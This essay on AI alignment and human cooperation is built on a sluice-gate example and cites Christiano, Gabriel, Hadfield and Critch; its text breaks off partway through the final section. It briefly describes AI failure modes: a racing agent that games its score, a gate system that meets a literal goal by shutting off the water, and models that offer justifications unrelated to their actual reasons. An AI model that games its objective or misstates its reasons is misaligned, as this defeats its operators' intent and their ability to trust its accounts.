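# Aligning machines with people and aligning people with each other

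## Two kinds of alignment: machines with people, and people with each other

In artificial intelligence research, *alignment* means making an AI system act on people's intentions or values. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe the problem as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. This is difficult because designers have to give a system a goal they can specify, which is rarely exactly the one they have in mind. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) recounts a well-known case in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a racing game, and it went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

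An AI system's *principal* is the person or body it acts for. The word comes from economics, where a principal hires an agent and must find ways to check that the agent does the work. Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like those people judged well. Voudouris and colleagues point out that human judgements also enter at every other stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the system and overseeing it at work.

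A second and much older problem is how people whose interests or values conflict can agree, compromise or cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Its examples range from changing lanes in busy traffic to preparing for pandemics. It describes alignment as "vertical" coordination, between a machine and a clear principal, and cooperation as "horizontal" coordination, among several principals.

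### Two villages and a sluice gate

Two villages share a river. A sluice gate at a fork in the channel sends part of the water to the upper village and the rest to the lower one. An AI system runs the gate on an operator's instructions.

Suppose the villages have agreed on equal shares, and the operator tells the system to keep the two channels level. The system learns to shut the gate altogether, which keeps both channels at zero, and the fields dry out. This is a failure of human-machine alignment, since the villagers all agree about the water.

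Now suppose that the system does exactly what its operator intends. She wants the upper village to get sixty per cent of the water because more people live there, and the gate delivers that share. People in the lower village think they have the better claim because their grandparents dug the channel, and somebody breaks the gate. Making the system follow its operator more closely would not fix this, because the failure is one of human-human alignment.

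Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize this separation in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each delegate to a machine, and the machines deal with one another on their behalf. For example, two villages might each have an AI negotiator. A control problem arises when a negotiator does not act in line with its own village's preferences, and a cooperation problem arises when the negotiators fail to work well together. Two perfectly obedient negotiators can therefore still leave both villages worse off than necessary. The paper divides each problem into alignment, which is how similar the players' preferences are, and capabilities, which is how competent the players are at satisfying those preferences. It shows theoretically and empirically how these measures determine the principals' welfare.

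### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, deliberately defines alignment narrowly. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He also calls this *intent alignment*.

The definition concerns motive. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for H, believing that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was only wrong about what that is. A gate system that shares the water equally every day, when its operator wanted equal shares over the whole season, would count as aligned for the same reason. Knowing more about what the operator wants would make the system more useful but not more aligned.

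Christiano defines alignment narrowly, as getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and separates this from working out which thing is right. He prefers the narrow definition because a broader one would include subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also concedes that his definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to have a motive, and he finds the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human operator, even more troublesome.

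H is a single operator. The definition doesn't mention the lower village, so a gate that serves the operator faithfully is intent-aligned however bitterly the lower village resents her. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano spoke of an AI trying to do what "you" want and, a few sentences later, what "we" want. His example of misalignment was a system set on making paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. Moving from "you" to "we" makes little difference in that example, because practically everyone would object to the paperclips, but it matters a good deal with water, where the operator and the lower village may want different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the general point that the usual description of alignment, as acting in accordance with human intentions or values, leaves open whose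 values are the target.

Sometimes it is obvious what an AI should be aligned with. Stanford's business school reported a conference speaker's example of a company that uses AI to answer employees' questions from its own records, where the company's code of conduct plainly governs. Other cases are harder because, as the political economist Andy Hall remarked at the conference, different people want different things. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, an online discussion post, raises the same difficulty and argues that if people are not aligned with each other, aligning any AI system with "humans in general" will be very hard. A commenter replied that most near-term systems don't need to be aligned with humans in general, and that an AI bought to help run the traffic lights can simply be aligned with its buyer. The commenter worried about systems that laboratories build without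 any buyer, knowing that the impact will be huge. This is a fair answer as long as everyone affected accepts the buyer's right to decide, which the lower village does not.

### The technical and the normative part

Gabriel divides the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to build a chosen set of values or principles into a machine so that its behaviour reliably follows them. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to choose.

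Gabriel lists six things an agent might follow, and they lead to different decisions at the gate. The system could follow the operator's instructions to the letter, or what she intended by them. It could follow the preferences her past behaviour reveals, or the ones she would have if she were rational and well informed. It could serve her interests, whatever she prefers. Or it could do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, partly because moral principles account for justice and rights when a decision affects a group, as any division of water does.

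Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the view that engineers could finish the technical part and load whatever values people settle on afterwards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Rights, by contrast, mark out things that nobody may do to a person for the sake of a larger total. It may therefore be harder to guarantee that a system that learns by maximising will follow a rule such as never letting the gate cut off a household's drinking water, however much the harvest would gain. If so, the choice of method limits the choice of values. Gabriel raised this as a possibility in 2020. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 literature review, makes the related point that dividing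 the work into technical and normative parts is convenient for limiting a paper's scope but obscures how the two interact.

None of this requires the villages to agree on what is good or who deserves what. Gabriel assumes that people will continue to hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value, as the political philosopher John Rawls observed. They need only agree on principles for a particular subject, in this case AI, and they may accept the same principle for different reasons. The upper village might protect drinking water out of religious duty and the lower village out of prudence. Rawls calls such an agreement an overlapping consensus. Another approach that Gabriel considers requires even less agreement, because it combines individual views by a fair rule, such as a vote. Christiano's definition therefore requires no agreement between people, and Gabriel's normative part requires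 at most an agreement on how the machine should behave. The two villages could still loathe each other even if the gate ran on good principles.

### Social alignment and the cooperative interface

An AI system can also change how people deal with one another, whatever values it follows. In *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, Jonker (2023) calls this subject *social alignment* and distinguishes it from value alignment. Research on value alignment, as he describes it, concerns whether an AI system's preferences and goals are compatible with those of its users and others with a stake in it. Social alignment concerns how automation affects the *cooperative interface*, his term for the norms, practices and technologies that allow people to cooperate and make some ways of cooperating easier than others.

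In his example, two drivers approach a road junction from opposite directions, and one wants to turn across the other's path. Both are in a hurry, and neither wants a crash. The turn signal lever is part of the car's ordinary interface, since the driver uses it to operate the car. The light is part of the cooperative interface, because it shows the other driver that he means to turn, so she can slow down for him. Without the light, he would have to wave or she would have to read his face, and a tinted windscreen could hide both.

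Road design also affects how drivers cooperate. A four-way stop relies heavily on drivers choosing to be polite. Traffic lights put safety ahead of that autonomy, and can be maddening on an empty road. Jonker treats the choice between them as partly an empirical question and partly a question of which style of cooperation people value, including whether they want drivers to get regular practice in being considerate. Making every car obey its driver perfectly would not answer either question.

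In the river example, perhaps a keeper from each village walked up to the sluice every morning before the AI system came, and the two of them set the gate by hand, argued, and dealt with a few other matters while they were there. The system may now deliver exactly the split that both villages want but end the meeting, which is the kind of loss Jonker conjectures automation can bring.

Jonker gives a practical and a conceptual reason for not treating social alignment as just value alignment with cooperation as the value. The practical reason is that people who work on value alignment have neglected these questions, so a separate name draws attention to them even if the concept of value alignment is broad enough to cover them. The conceptual reason is that engineering a system to suit given goals leaves out how people and institutions respond to the system. It also takes the goals as fixed,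 whereas people often form and revise their goals while cooperating. The point about goals seems stronger, because a designer could at least try to predict how the villagers will respond to the gate but cannot build in goals they have yet to form.

Social alignment in this sense falls short of agreement between the villages. Jonker wants to know how AI affects the means of cooperating, and which changes people should welcome. He does not propose to maximise cooperation, or even to keep it at its present level.

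### An unsettled term

"Human-human alignment" is not a settled term, and authors use it and similar terms to mean different things. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that most technical discussion concerns one person and one agent, and they call for serious thought about "social value alignment" as well. Jonker distinguishes this from his own subject, despite the similar name. He reads it as a call for value alignment techniques to take everyone's values into account, which is human-machine alignment with many principals. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* uses "value alignment between people and groups" to mean people finding points of agreement on polarised issues.

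Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, uses "horizontal alignment" for methods that bring opposed camps closer, and contrasts it with the "vertical" alignment of a machine. Her example is Community Notes on the platform X, which features a note when people from both camps rate it well, whether or not a majority does. In a more recent conversation, recorded in archive.tw's *Platform Originals* (2026), Tang used "Reverse Alignment" for institutions and infrastructure that let people understand, question, modify, repair and exit the AI systems around them. The event's host also took the phrase to include how humans align with AI.

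There is a case against extending the word "alignment" at all. In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, Peli Grietzer (2024) counts six problems that people already call "the alignment problem", including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible, and getting good long-term outcomes for society. Grietzer is wary of adding an "institutional alignment problem", because the phrase implies that good institutions work by inducing people to carry out a preconceived utility function, a single ranking of all outcomes. The same warning applies to "human-human alignment" if the term suggests that everybody must end up wanting the same thing, since two villages can share a river peacefully without that.

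It is safer to use the term broadly, to mean bringing people into agreement, compromise or cooperation with each other. The villagers may reach *convergence*, where they come to hold the same or closer values. They may reach a *compromise*, where they keep their values but accept an arrangement that each side prefers to continued conflict. They may find *common ground*, a statement or policy that both sides accept, such as a rule that nobody touches the gate at night. *Bridging*, the principle behind Community Notes, means selecting content because people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. In some conflicts values hardly matter. If each village gains by drawing extra water, but the river runs dry when both do it, they face a *social dilemma* and need a way to hold each other to restraint. In *aggregation*, somebody combines the villagers' differing preferences into one decision,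 or one target for the machine, but the villagers may still disagree as much as they did before.

### Agreeing by means of AI, and agreeing about AI

People can use an AI system to reach an agreement, and they can also agree on how an AI system should behave. Tang's conversation in archive.tw includes an example of each. The first is from 2015, when the Taiwanese platform vTaiwan used Polis, a program that maps where participants' opinions divide and overlap, to look for consensus in a dispute between Uber drivers and taxi drivers. It found consensus on matters such as taxation and insurance. Tang recalls that this took three weeks, and that turning the consensus into law and administrative practice took about three years.

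In the same conversation, Tang asks how public feedback should enter a model's "constitution", the written rules that guide its behaviour, and how a laboratory could prove that it had trained the model on the rules the public revised. Here people have to agree about the AI system, and they could do so without using a computer.

The two villages might let an AI mediator help them settle a quarrel over grazing, or meet without any machine to decide what the gate may do in a drought. They might also ask the mediator to help them write the rules for the gate, but they would need to know whom the mediator was acting for before they relied on its draft.

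## What it means for people to be aligned with each other

Alignment between people could mean any of four things, and a group can have one without the rest. Suppose the two villages have stopped fighting over the sluice gate. The villagers may now hold the same values. They may still want different things, but each side can get what it wants without spoiling the other's plans. They may follow the same rules about the gate, whatever each of them wants. Or they may have accepted somebody's decision about the water, even if some of them think it was wrong.

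### Holding the same values

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant mocks the idea that people who want the same thing must be in harmony. He recalls a supposed pledge by King Francis I of France: what my brother Charles wants, I want too. Charles, the Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, wanted Milan. Francis wanted it too, and they went to war over it.

The two kings, Francis and Charles, share a value only in the sense that each wants to rule Milan himself. If both had simply wanted Milan to have good government, they would have had much less to fight about. The same kind of conflict can arise at the river. If every villager believes that people should look after their own village first, that shared belief is enough to get the gate broken.

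Impartial values don't rule out conflict either. Both villages might want the largest harvest along the whole river, wherever it grows. If each believes that its own soil is better, they will still quarrel over the water, at least until they find evidence that both trust.

People with quite different values often get on well, sometimes because of the difference. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for machine learning researchers, describes markets as "alignment mechanisms". It quotes Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest. The butcher would rather have the money and his customer would rather have the meat, so both gain from the sale.

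### Having compatible goals

The butcher and his customer can both get what they want, so their goals are compatible, unlike those of Francis and Charles. Compatible goals are closer than shared values to what most people need from their neighbours.

Whether goals are compatible depends partly on circumstances. Both villages can fill their channels in a wet spring but not in a dry August, even though their goals haven't changed. Position also matters. Hadfield and colleagues give irrigation as an example of misaligned incentives, because farmers near the source and farmers at the far end of the channel face different problems. A farmer upstream can take his water first, and he gains little by clearing silt below his own fields. Building a reservoir might reduce conflict between these farmers more than discussing their values would.

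Two sides may fail to reach or keep to an arrangement even if both would be happy with it. For example, two villages that share a river might both be content with modest shares of its water and still empty it.

### Following the same rules

The game economists call the *prisoner's dilemma* shows how this can happen. Each village either keeps to its share or draws extra water at night. If both keep to their shares, each gets a benefit of 3. If both draw extra, the river runs low and each gets 1. If only one draws extra, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose a warden fines a village 3 whenever it draws extra.

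| What the other village does | Benefit from keeping to the share | Benefit from drawing extra, no fine | Benefit from drawing extra, with a fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its share | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Draws extra | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Without the fine, a village does better by drawing extra whatever its neighbour does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour keeps to its share, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour draws extra. Both therefore draw extra and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. With the fine, a village does better by keeping to its share whatever its neighbour does, so both get 3 and neither pays the fine. The fine changes the villagers' behaviour but not their values, since they want water as much as before and care no more about each other.

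The fine has to be above 2 to make honesty the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Hadfield and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting in such games, greed and fear. Greed is the gain from cheating a neighbour who cooperates, which here is 5 minus 3, or 2. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a neighbour who cheats, which is 1 minus 0, or 1. A fine of 1.5 would outweigh the fear but not the greed, so a village would keep to its share if it expected its neighbour to cheat, but would still cheat if it expected its neighbour to be honest.

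The warden also has to catch people often enough. If he catches a cheat two times in three, a fine of 3 costs her only 2 on average, and she no longer has a reason to stop. The tutorial quotes an account of the New England groundfishery, where most of the fishermen who broke the rules got away with it and others then broke them too. Enforcement also creates another social dilemma, because fining a neighbour takes effort and loses friends, so each villager would rather leave the warden's job to someone else.

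Even a rule that everybody follows willingly may favour one side. In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky are both stable conventions, because neither person gains by going alone. Taking turns would be fairer, but Hadfield and colleagues point out that it is more complicated because it requires memory. If the upper village has always filled its channel first, the lower village may accept this for years to avoid a fight.

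### Accepting a common decision

People can share a rule and disagree about what it requires. Suppose both villages accept that in a drought, drinking water comes before crops. In August the lower village says there is a drought, and the upper village says it's an ordinary dry spell. Following the rule more faithfully won't resolve this, so they need a person or procedure whose answer both sides will accept as final, such as a council of elders, a court or a vote.

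People can accept a decision in this sense without agreeing with it. The upper village's farmers may think the elders have misjudged the weather and still leave the gate alone, perhaps only because they expect to win the next dispute. Accepting the decision also doesn't mean that they would come to agree with it after long reflection.

The difficult case is obedience out of fear. A farmer who leaves the gate alone because an armed guard stands beside it looks just like one who respects the elders, until the guard leaves. But force can't fully explain why people obey. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) take up an argument from the economist Kaushik Basu. If the police won't arrest, the judges won't rule and the president ignores the courts, nobody enforces the law. Even the most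 elaborate state depends on officials who cooperate voluntarily, just as somebody has to persuade the guard to protect the gate.

### A score for misalignment

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure how much the goals in a group conflict. They adapted a model of public controversy to cover groups of people, AI systems or both. For a single subject, such as the river, their misalignment score is the probability that two different members, chosen at random, have incompatible goals.

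The calculation is simple when there are two goals and each rules out the other. If *a* people hold one goal and *b* people hold the other, in a group of *n*, then

score = 2*ab* / *n*(*n* − 1).

If ten villagers choosing between two settings of the gate split 5 to 5, the score is 50/90, or 0.56. If they split 9 to 1, it is 18/90, or 0.20. For any number of incompatible goals, the score is highest when people divide evenly among them. In a large population, this maximum is close to 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. Ten villagers can score slightly above 0.5 because no villager is paired with himself.

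Most goals conflict only partly, so Kierans and colleagues multiply the score by a number from 0 (fully compatible goals) to 1 (goals that exclude each other). Suppose half the villagers want equal shares, half want a sixty-forty split, and someone who knows them puts the conflict at 0.4. Their score falls from 0.56 to 0.22.

People may also care about a subject to different degrees, so each person gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each pair's conflict by the geometric mean of their two weights, which is the square root of the weights' product. If five villagers give the river a weight of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.4, the geometric mean for a pair on opposite sides is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The score is 0.33 if the two sides' goals exclude each other, and 0.13 if the conflict between them is 0.4.

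Kierans and colleagues average the scores across subjects, so their model can represent people who are allies on one subject and opponents on another. In one of their examples, a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system score 0.09 on groceries and 0.42 on household goods, where the system's recommendations lead the customer to buy things she regrets. Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and conflict values themselves, so the example illustrates the method but does not measure a real shop. The average also depends on which subjects someone chooses to include. Ten villagers who are split evenly over the river but agree completely about the date of the harvest festival score 0.28 overall, although agreeing about the festival does not reduce their disagreement over the river.

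The Milan case is a problem for the score because the result depends on how the two kings' goals are worded. In this model a goal never conflicts with itself, so if somebody writes both goals as "to have Milan", the kings' misalignment is 0. If she writes them as "Francis rules Milan" and "Charles rules Milan", it is 1, the highest possible score. She therefore has to understand the quarrel before she can word the goals correctly.

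The score also leaves out rules and people's reasons for their goals. The warden's fine stops the villages from drawing extra water, but the score stays the same because it is based on their goals, which the fine doesn't change. Five villagers who want more water for their children count the same as five who want it for an ornamental pond, although a mediator would probably begin by asking what the water was for.

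Kierans and colleagues list other omissions. Their model treats goals as fixed at one moment, although the calculation could be repeated over time. It also leaves out power and the ways goals might help each other. Leaving out power seems especially serious when combined with the weights. Suppose the upper village barely thinks about the river and gives it a weight of 0.01, while the lower village depends on it and gives it 1. The geometric mean is only 0.1, so the score drops to about 0.06 despite an even split and complete conflict. But if the upper village controls the gate, its indifference may be exactly what endangers the lower village. The score is more useful for comparing the same group at different times, such as before and after a negotiation, as long as whoever calculates it describes the goals the same way both times.

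### Hadfield's account of shared judgements

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, puts rules and accepted decisions at the centre of alignment. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that people live in cooperative groups, which coordinate on shared judgements of what is acceptable, and that these judgements shape what goes on in each person's head. She criticises the usual picture, in which developers extract preferences from people's heads and build them into a model, as inaccurate about people and unsafe for machines. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the talk, at ICML, societies achieve alignment by bringing individual behaviour into line with the shared judgements, not by giving everybody the same preferences or average ones.

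The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the mechanism, drawing on earlier work by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. A group needs a *classification institution*, which sorts behaviour into acceptable and punishable. This may be a court, a council of elders, or a pattern that emerges from people's talk around the fire. Members then punish the punishable behaviour, even when it hasn't harmed them. They may mock the offender, refuse to trade with him or, in bad cases, drive him out. Self-interested people foresee this and avoid the behaviour.

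On this account the villages don't need an official warden, because the villagers punish wrongdoers themselves. Why they would bother is a challenging open question, according to the essay. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers. The group may punish members who fail to punish others. Or people may punish to signal that they still support the order and don't want it to collapse.

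They also have to punish the same things. If half the villagers shun a man for opening the gate at night and the other half shun him for closing it, he can't tell which he should do. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that a classification institution can coordinate people only if it has certain "legal attributes", including clarity, stability, generality and neutrality. Legal philosophers had already connected such attributes with the rule of law, but Hadfield and Weingast arrive at them by asking what would make ordinary people willing to enforce the same judgements.

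A study of simulated agents gives some support to the idea that institutions help people coordinate. In the study, which Hadfield and colleagues describe, seven agents learned by trial and error to gather apples from patches that could run out for good. An agent could give up 10 points to remove another from the game for a while, and got 20 points back if the other had been harvesting from a forbidden patch. In one version, the agents could visit an "altar" that showed which patches were allowed, and in the other the rule was hidden. With the altar, the agents gathered more apples in total, used up fewer patches and made fewer wrongful punishments. This suggests that a visible common source of judgements helps agents coordinate. The study doesn't explain why anyone would punish others when doing so loses them points, because the researchers designed the game so that correct punishment gained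 points overall.

### Three proposals, including juries

Based on this account, the ICML abstract proposes that developers build *normatively competent* agents, train models to justify what they do, and use real juries to oversee how models behave.

Normative competence is the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts and what it punishes. Hadfield gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid per box would walk around it, because he can imagine what his employer and others would say. No list of norms could cover every such case, and norms change, as those on mask-wearing did during the COVID pandemic.

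Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, tested this ability in language models in *Reading the Room*. They put a newcomer into a group of AI agents that were debating difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as using more than 400 words or writing "brimble" for "because". Otherwise they answered "No response." A newcomer with only a memory of past debates largely failed to learn the rules, even when it was a leading model. Extra components for inferring rules helped, but unevenly. When the group also had pointless habits, the models copied these along with the rule, and kept copying them even when the researchers penalised them for it. The rules were arbitrary by design, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle rules they already know from training, such as the rule against theft.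 But they suggest that models can imitate a community without grasping what it enforces.

In the second proposal, Hadfield would train models by reinforcement learning to give justifications that hold up when others criticise them. The proposal draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people evolved the ability to reason largely so that they could justify themselves to others and criticise others' excuses. If I didn't collect berries today, I expect somebody to ask why. My first excuse is likely to be self-serving, but the exchange can still lead the group to a better judgement. Communities also have norms for argument. For example, lawyers expect consistency with earlier judgements, and nobody may argue the opposite of what he argued last week just because it now suits him. One danger is that a model might learn to give reasons that people accept but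 that have little to do with why it acted.

In the third proposal, ordinary people sit on juries and judge whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local politician writes to the agent, urging the retailer to drop a supplier said to have insulted a wealthy local resident. A general rule against giving in to political pressure might not settle whether the agent may take the insult into account. The agent could refer the question to a human jury. Since there would be far too many questions for people to answer, it could also rely on a prediction of what a jury would say. Human juries would regularly decide real cases to keep the predictions accurate. Jurors would be selected through democratic procedures rather than by the developers.

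Such a jury would give people a common decision that they could accept without sharing each other's values. Whether they should accept it depends on how the jurors are chosen and how the questions are framed. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, a study of citizen juries on AI ethics, found them promising but also found that the process narrowed the problems people could raise and discouraged alternative ways of knowing. Predicted verdicts are also likely to be least reliable in the new kinds of cases for which an agent most needs a jury.

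### When the shared rules are unjust

A community can agree on a rule, enforce it reliably and still treat some of its members terribly. This is the most serious objection to treating shared rules as alignment, and much of the support for it comes from Hadfield's own materials. The tutorial cites a paper by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, whose title says that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or Anything Else)". It also describes a man among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who lost his group in a raid and wandered for years. He came to use brightly coloured feathers in his arrows and to eat animals that are taboo for the others. His neighbours, who are well aligned with each other, despise him for what he eats and mock his arrows, though he has done them no obvious harm.

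Hadfield and her co-authors even argue that arbitrary rules can be useful, because enforcing them helps keep a group's whole system of rules stable. But the stability of a system is not evidence that its rules are just. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly argues that institutions for AI agents may improve what the agents achieve together without directing it to any desirable purpose. An AI agent that learns to enforce whatever rules its community enforces will strengthen bad rules as well as good ones.

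Answering questions after her talk, Hadfield agreed that the world contains terrible values and communities, and called this "the human problem". She didn't think researchers could solve it by choosing good values and putting them into the machines, which would be undemocratic and wouldn't last. This is a reasonable answer to the question of who should choose the values, but it doesn't help the man with the colourful arrows.

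Her account allows better replies. An institution that relies on ordinary people to enforce its judgements has to keep their support. If the elders always rule in favour of the upper village, the lower village has no reason to help enforce their decisions. This puts some pressure on the elders to be neutral, but they need only enough enforcers. If nine villagers in ten live in the upper village, the elders can manage without the lower village. The tutorial itself quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who argue that conflicts over economic institutions usually end in favour of whoever has more political power.

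Another reply is that a stable legal order can survive changes to its rules, so reformers can correct an unjust rule without first destroying the order that upholds it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of businesses that once could turn customers away because of their race and now have to serve them. But the same flexibility would allow a legislature to bring the old rule back.

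The essay also draws on Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, an imaginary, well-informed observer whom people consult about their own conduct. Smith distinguishes being blamed from deserving blame, so a person who has absorbed her community's standards can ask whether its rules meet them. This seems to me the most promising reply, because it lets people criticise their community from within. A woman in the upper village could argue that if her neighbours believe water belongs to those who work for it, they can't ignore the fact that the lower village's grandparents dug the channel. But if her neighbours have never thought the people downstream deserved anything, she will have less to appeal to.

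Hadfield and her co-authors have in mind a democratic order, which they describe as one whose institutions reflect the equal worth and dignity of all and remain under the control of its members. By that standard, a majority that cuts off the lower village's water has done wrong, however stable the arrangement. But the idea of equal worth doesn't follow from their explanation of how groups coordinate punishment, which would apply just as well to a caste system. It is a separate moral claim, and anyone using the account to defend the lower village has to argue for it.

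## Serving many people without bringing them into agreement

Suppose the two villages dismiss their operator and have the AI system hold a vote on the gate every spring. The system counts the votes correctly and sets the gate according to the result. The villagers on the losing side still want what they wanted before the vote, and now they also know how many of their neighbours are against them. The system has aggregated the villagers' preferences without making the villages any less opposed.

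That is no argument against voting, which people often use when they have failed to agree but still have to decide. But a machine can follow a group's vote only if the vote produces a result, and sometimes it doesn't.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Ada, Bram and Cleo sit on the water board. They can choose equal shares, shares by population, or a reservoir that holds water back for August. Each has a clear order of preference.

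| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Equal shares | Shares by population | Reservoir |
| Bram | Shares by population | Reservoir | Equal shares |
| Cleo | Reservoir | Equal shares | Shares by population |

Ada and Cleo prefer equal shares to shares by population. Ada and Bram prefer shares by population to the reservoir. Bram and Cleo prefer the reservoir to equal shares. Whatever the board adopts, two of its three members would both prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

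A system that always obeyed the majority would never stop resetting the gate. If it holds a vote between two plans and then a vote between the winner and the remaining plan, the remaining plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, because every plan gets three points. The system already knows exactly how each member ranks the plans, so learning the rankings better would make no difference.

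The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If everybody prefers one plan to another, the group ranking should place that plan higher. The group's order of two plans should also depend only on how people order those two, so that nobody can change the order of equal shares and the reservoir by moving a third plan up or down her list. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others want.

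Arrow's theorem is about what a rule can guarantee for every possible set of rankings, and many actual groups never run into a cycle. If Bram moved equal shares to the top of his list, equal shares would beat both rivals. Cycles also disappear when an odd number of people vote on a single percentage for the upper village and each prefers settings closer to her own favourite. But anyone who builds a machine to rank options for a group, whatever its members' rankings, has to give up one of Arrow's conditions, and data about the members can't determine which one.

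### One person or several, one system or several

The water board has several people and one machine. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts cases of delegation by these two numbers, with the number of people first.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | Single/single: an operator runs the gate | Single/multi: an operator runs the gate, the pumps and a weather station |
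| **Several people** | Multi/single: both villages own one gate system | Multi/multi: each village sends its own AI negotiator |

An AI system can treat an institution as one person if the institution is united enough. Critch and Krueger do not settle how united is enough. For example, the lower village may look like a single party to the negotiations until its farmers quarrel over the share it has won.

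Critch and Krueger also argue, in what they call the *multiplicity thesis*, that a single/single case is unlikely to stay one if the system is powerful. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it. Once it works, its creators may discover that they never agreed on what it was for. They can also make money by selling copies, and rivals have reason to build their own. The thesis rests on familiar incentives rather than a measured trend.

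### Two owners and a wet Monday

One way around Arrow's result is to use more than rankings. Ada may barely care which plan wins, while Cleo's family goes hungry without the reservoir. If each owner of a machine could put a number, or *utility*, on what each outcome is worth to them, the machine could add up the numbers, with some weight for each owner. Somebody would then have to decide how one person's gain compares with another's.

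The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding up in this way. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off. When the owners share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when the owners' beliefs differ.

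Their example is about sharing a cake, but the same utilities work for water. The two villages own the gate system jointly, with equal weights, and it has a full tank to hand out. Each village values the whole tank at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The upper village puts the probability of rain on Monday at 0.9, and the lower village puts it at 0.3. Any rain will be too light to affect the crops.

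The villages could halve the tank, which is worth 20 to each. Or they could in effect bet on the weather, with the upper village getting the whole tank if it rains on Monday and the lower village getting it if Monday stays dry. Each village expects to win. The upper village's expected value is 0.9 × 30 = 27 and the lower village's is 0.7 × 30 = 21, so both prefer the bet to halving the tank.

No fixed pair of weights would make the machine carry out this bet, because the machine has to favour one village if Monday is wet and the other if it is dry. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient machine must use each owner's beliefs to estimate what is good for that owner, and must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to whatever the machine has since observed.

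If it rains on Monday, the upper village's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the lower village's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. If Monday is dry, the weights become 0.05 and 0.35, a ratio of 1 to 7.

With weights of 3 to 1, the upper village gets all the water, rather than three quarters of it. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Giving the upper village the whole tank scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, while halving it scores 20.

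### Whether the losing owner would still consent

The lower village had a reason to sign before Monday, though only by a margin of 21 to 20. Now it has no water, and if it could reopen the deal it would ask for half. It could also fairly say that it made no mistake, because it gave rain a three in ten chance and events with those odds happen often. The rule can't distinguish bad luck from bad judgement based on one day's weather.

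In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated what a losing owner would foresee. They built an agent that moved across a grid towards one of two goals. The first owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five went astray.

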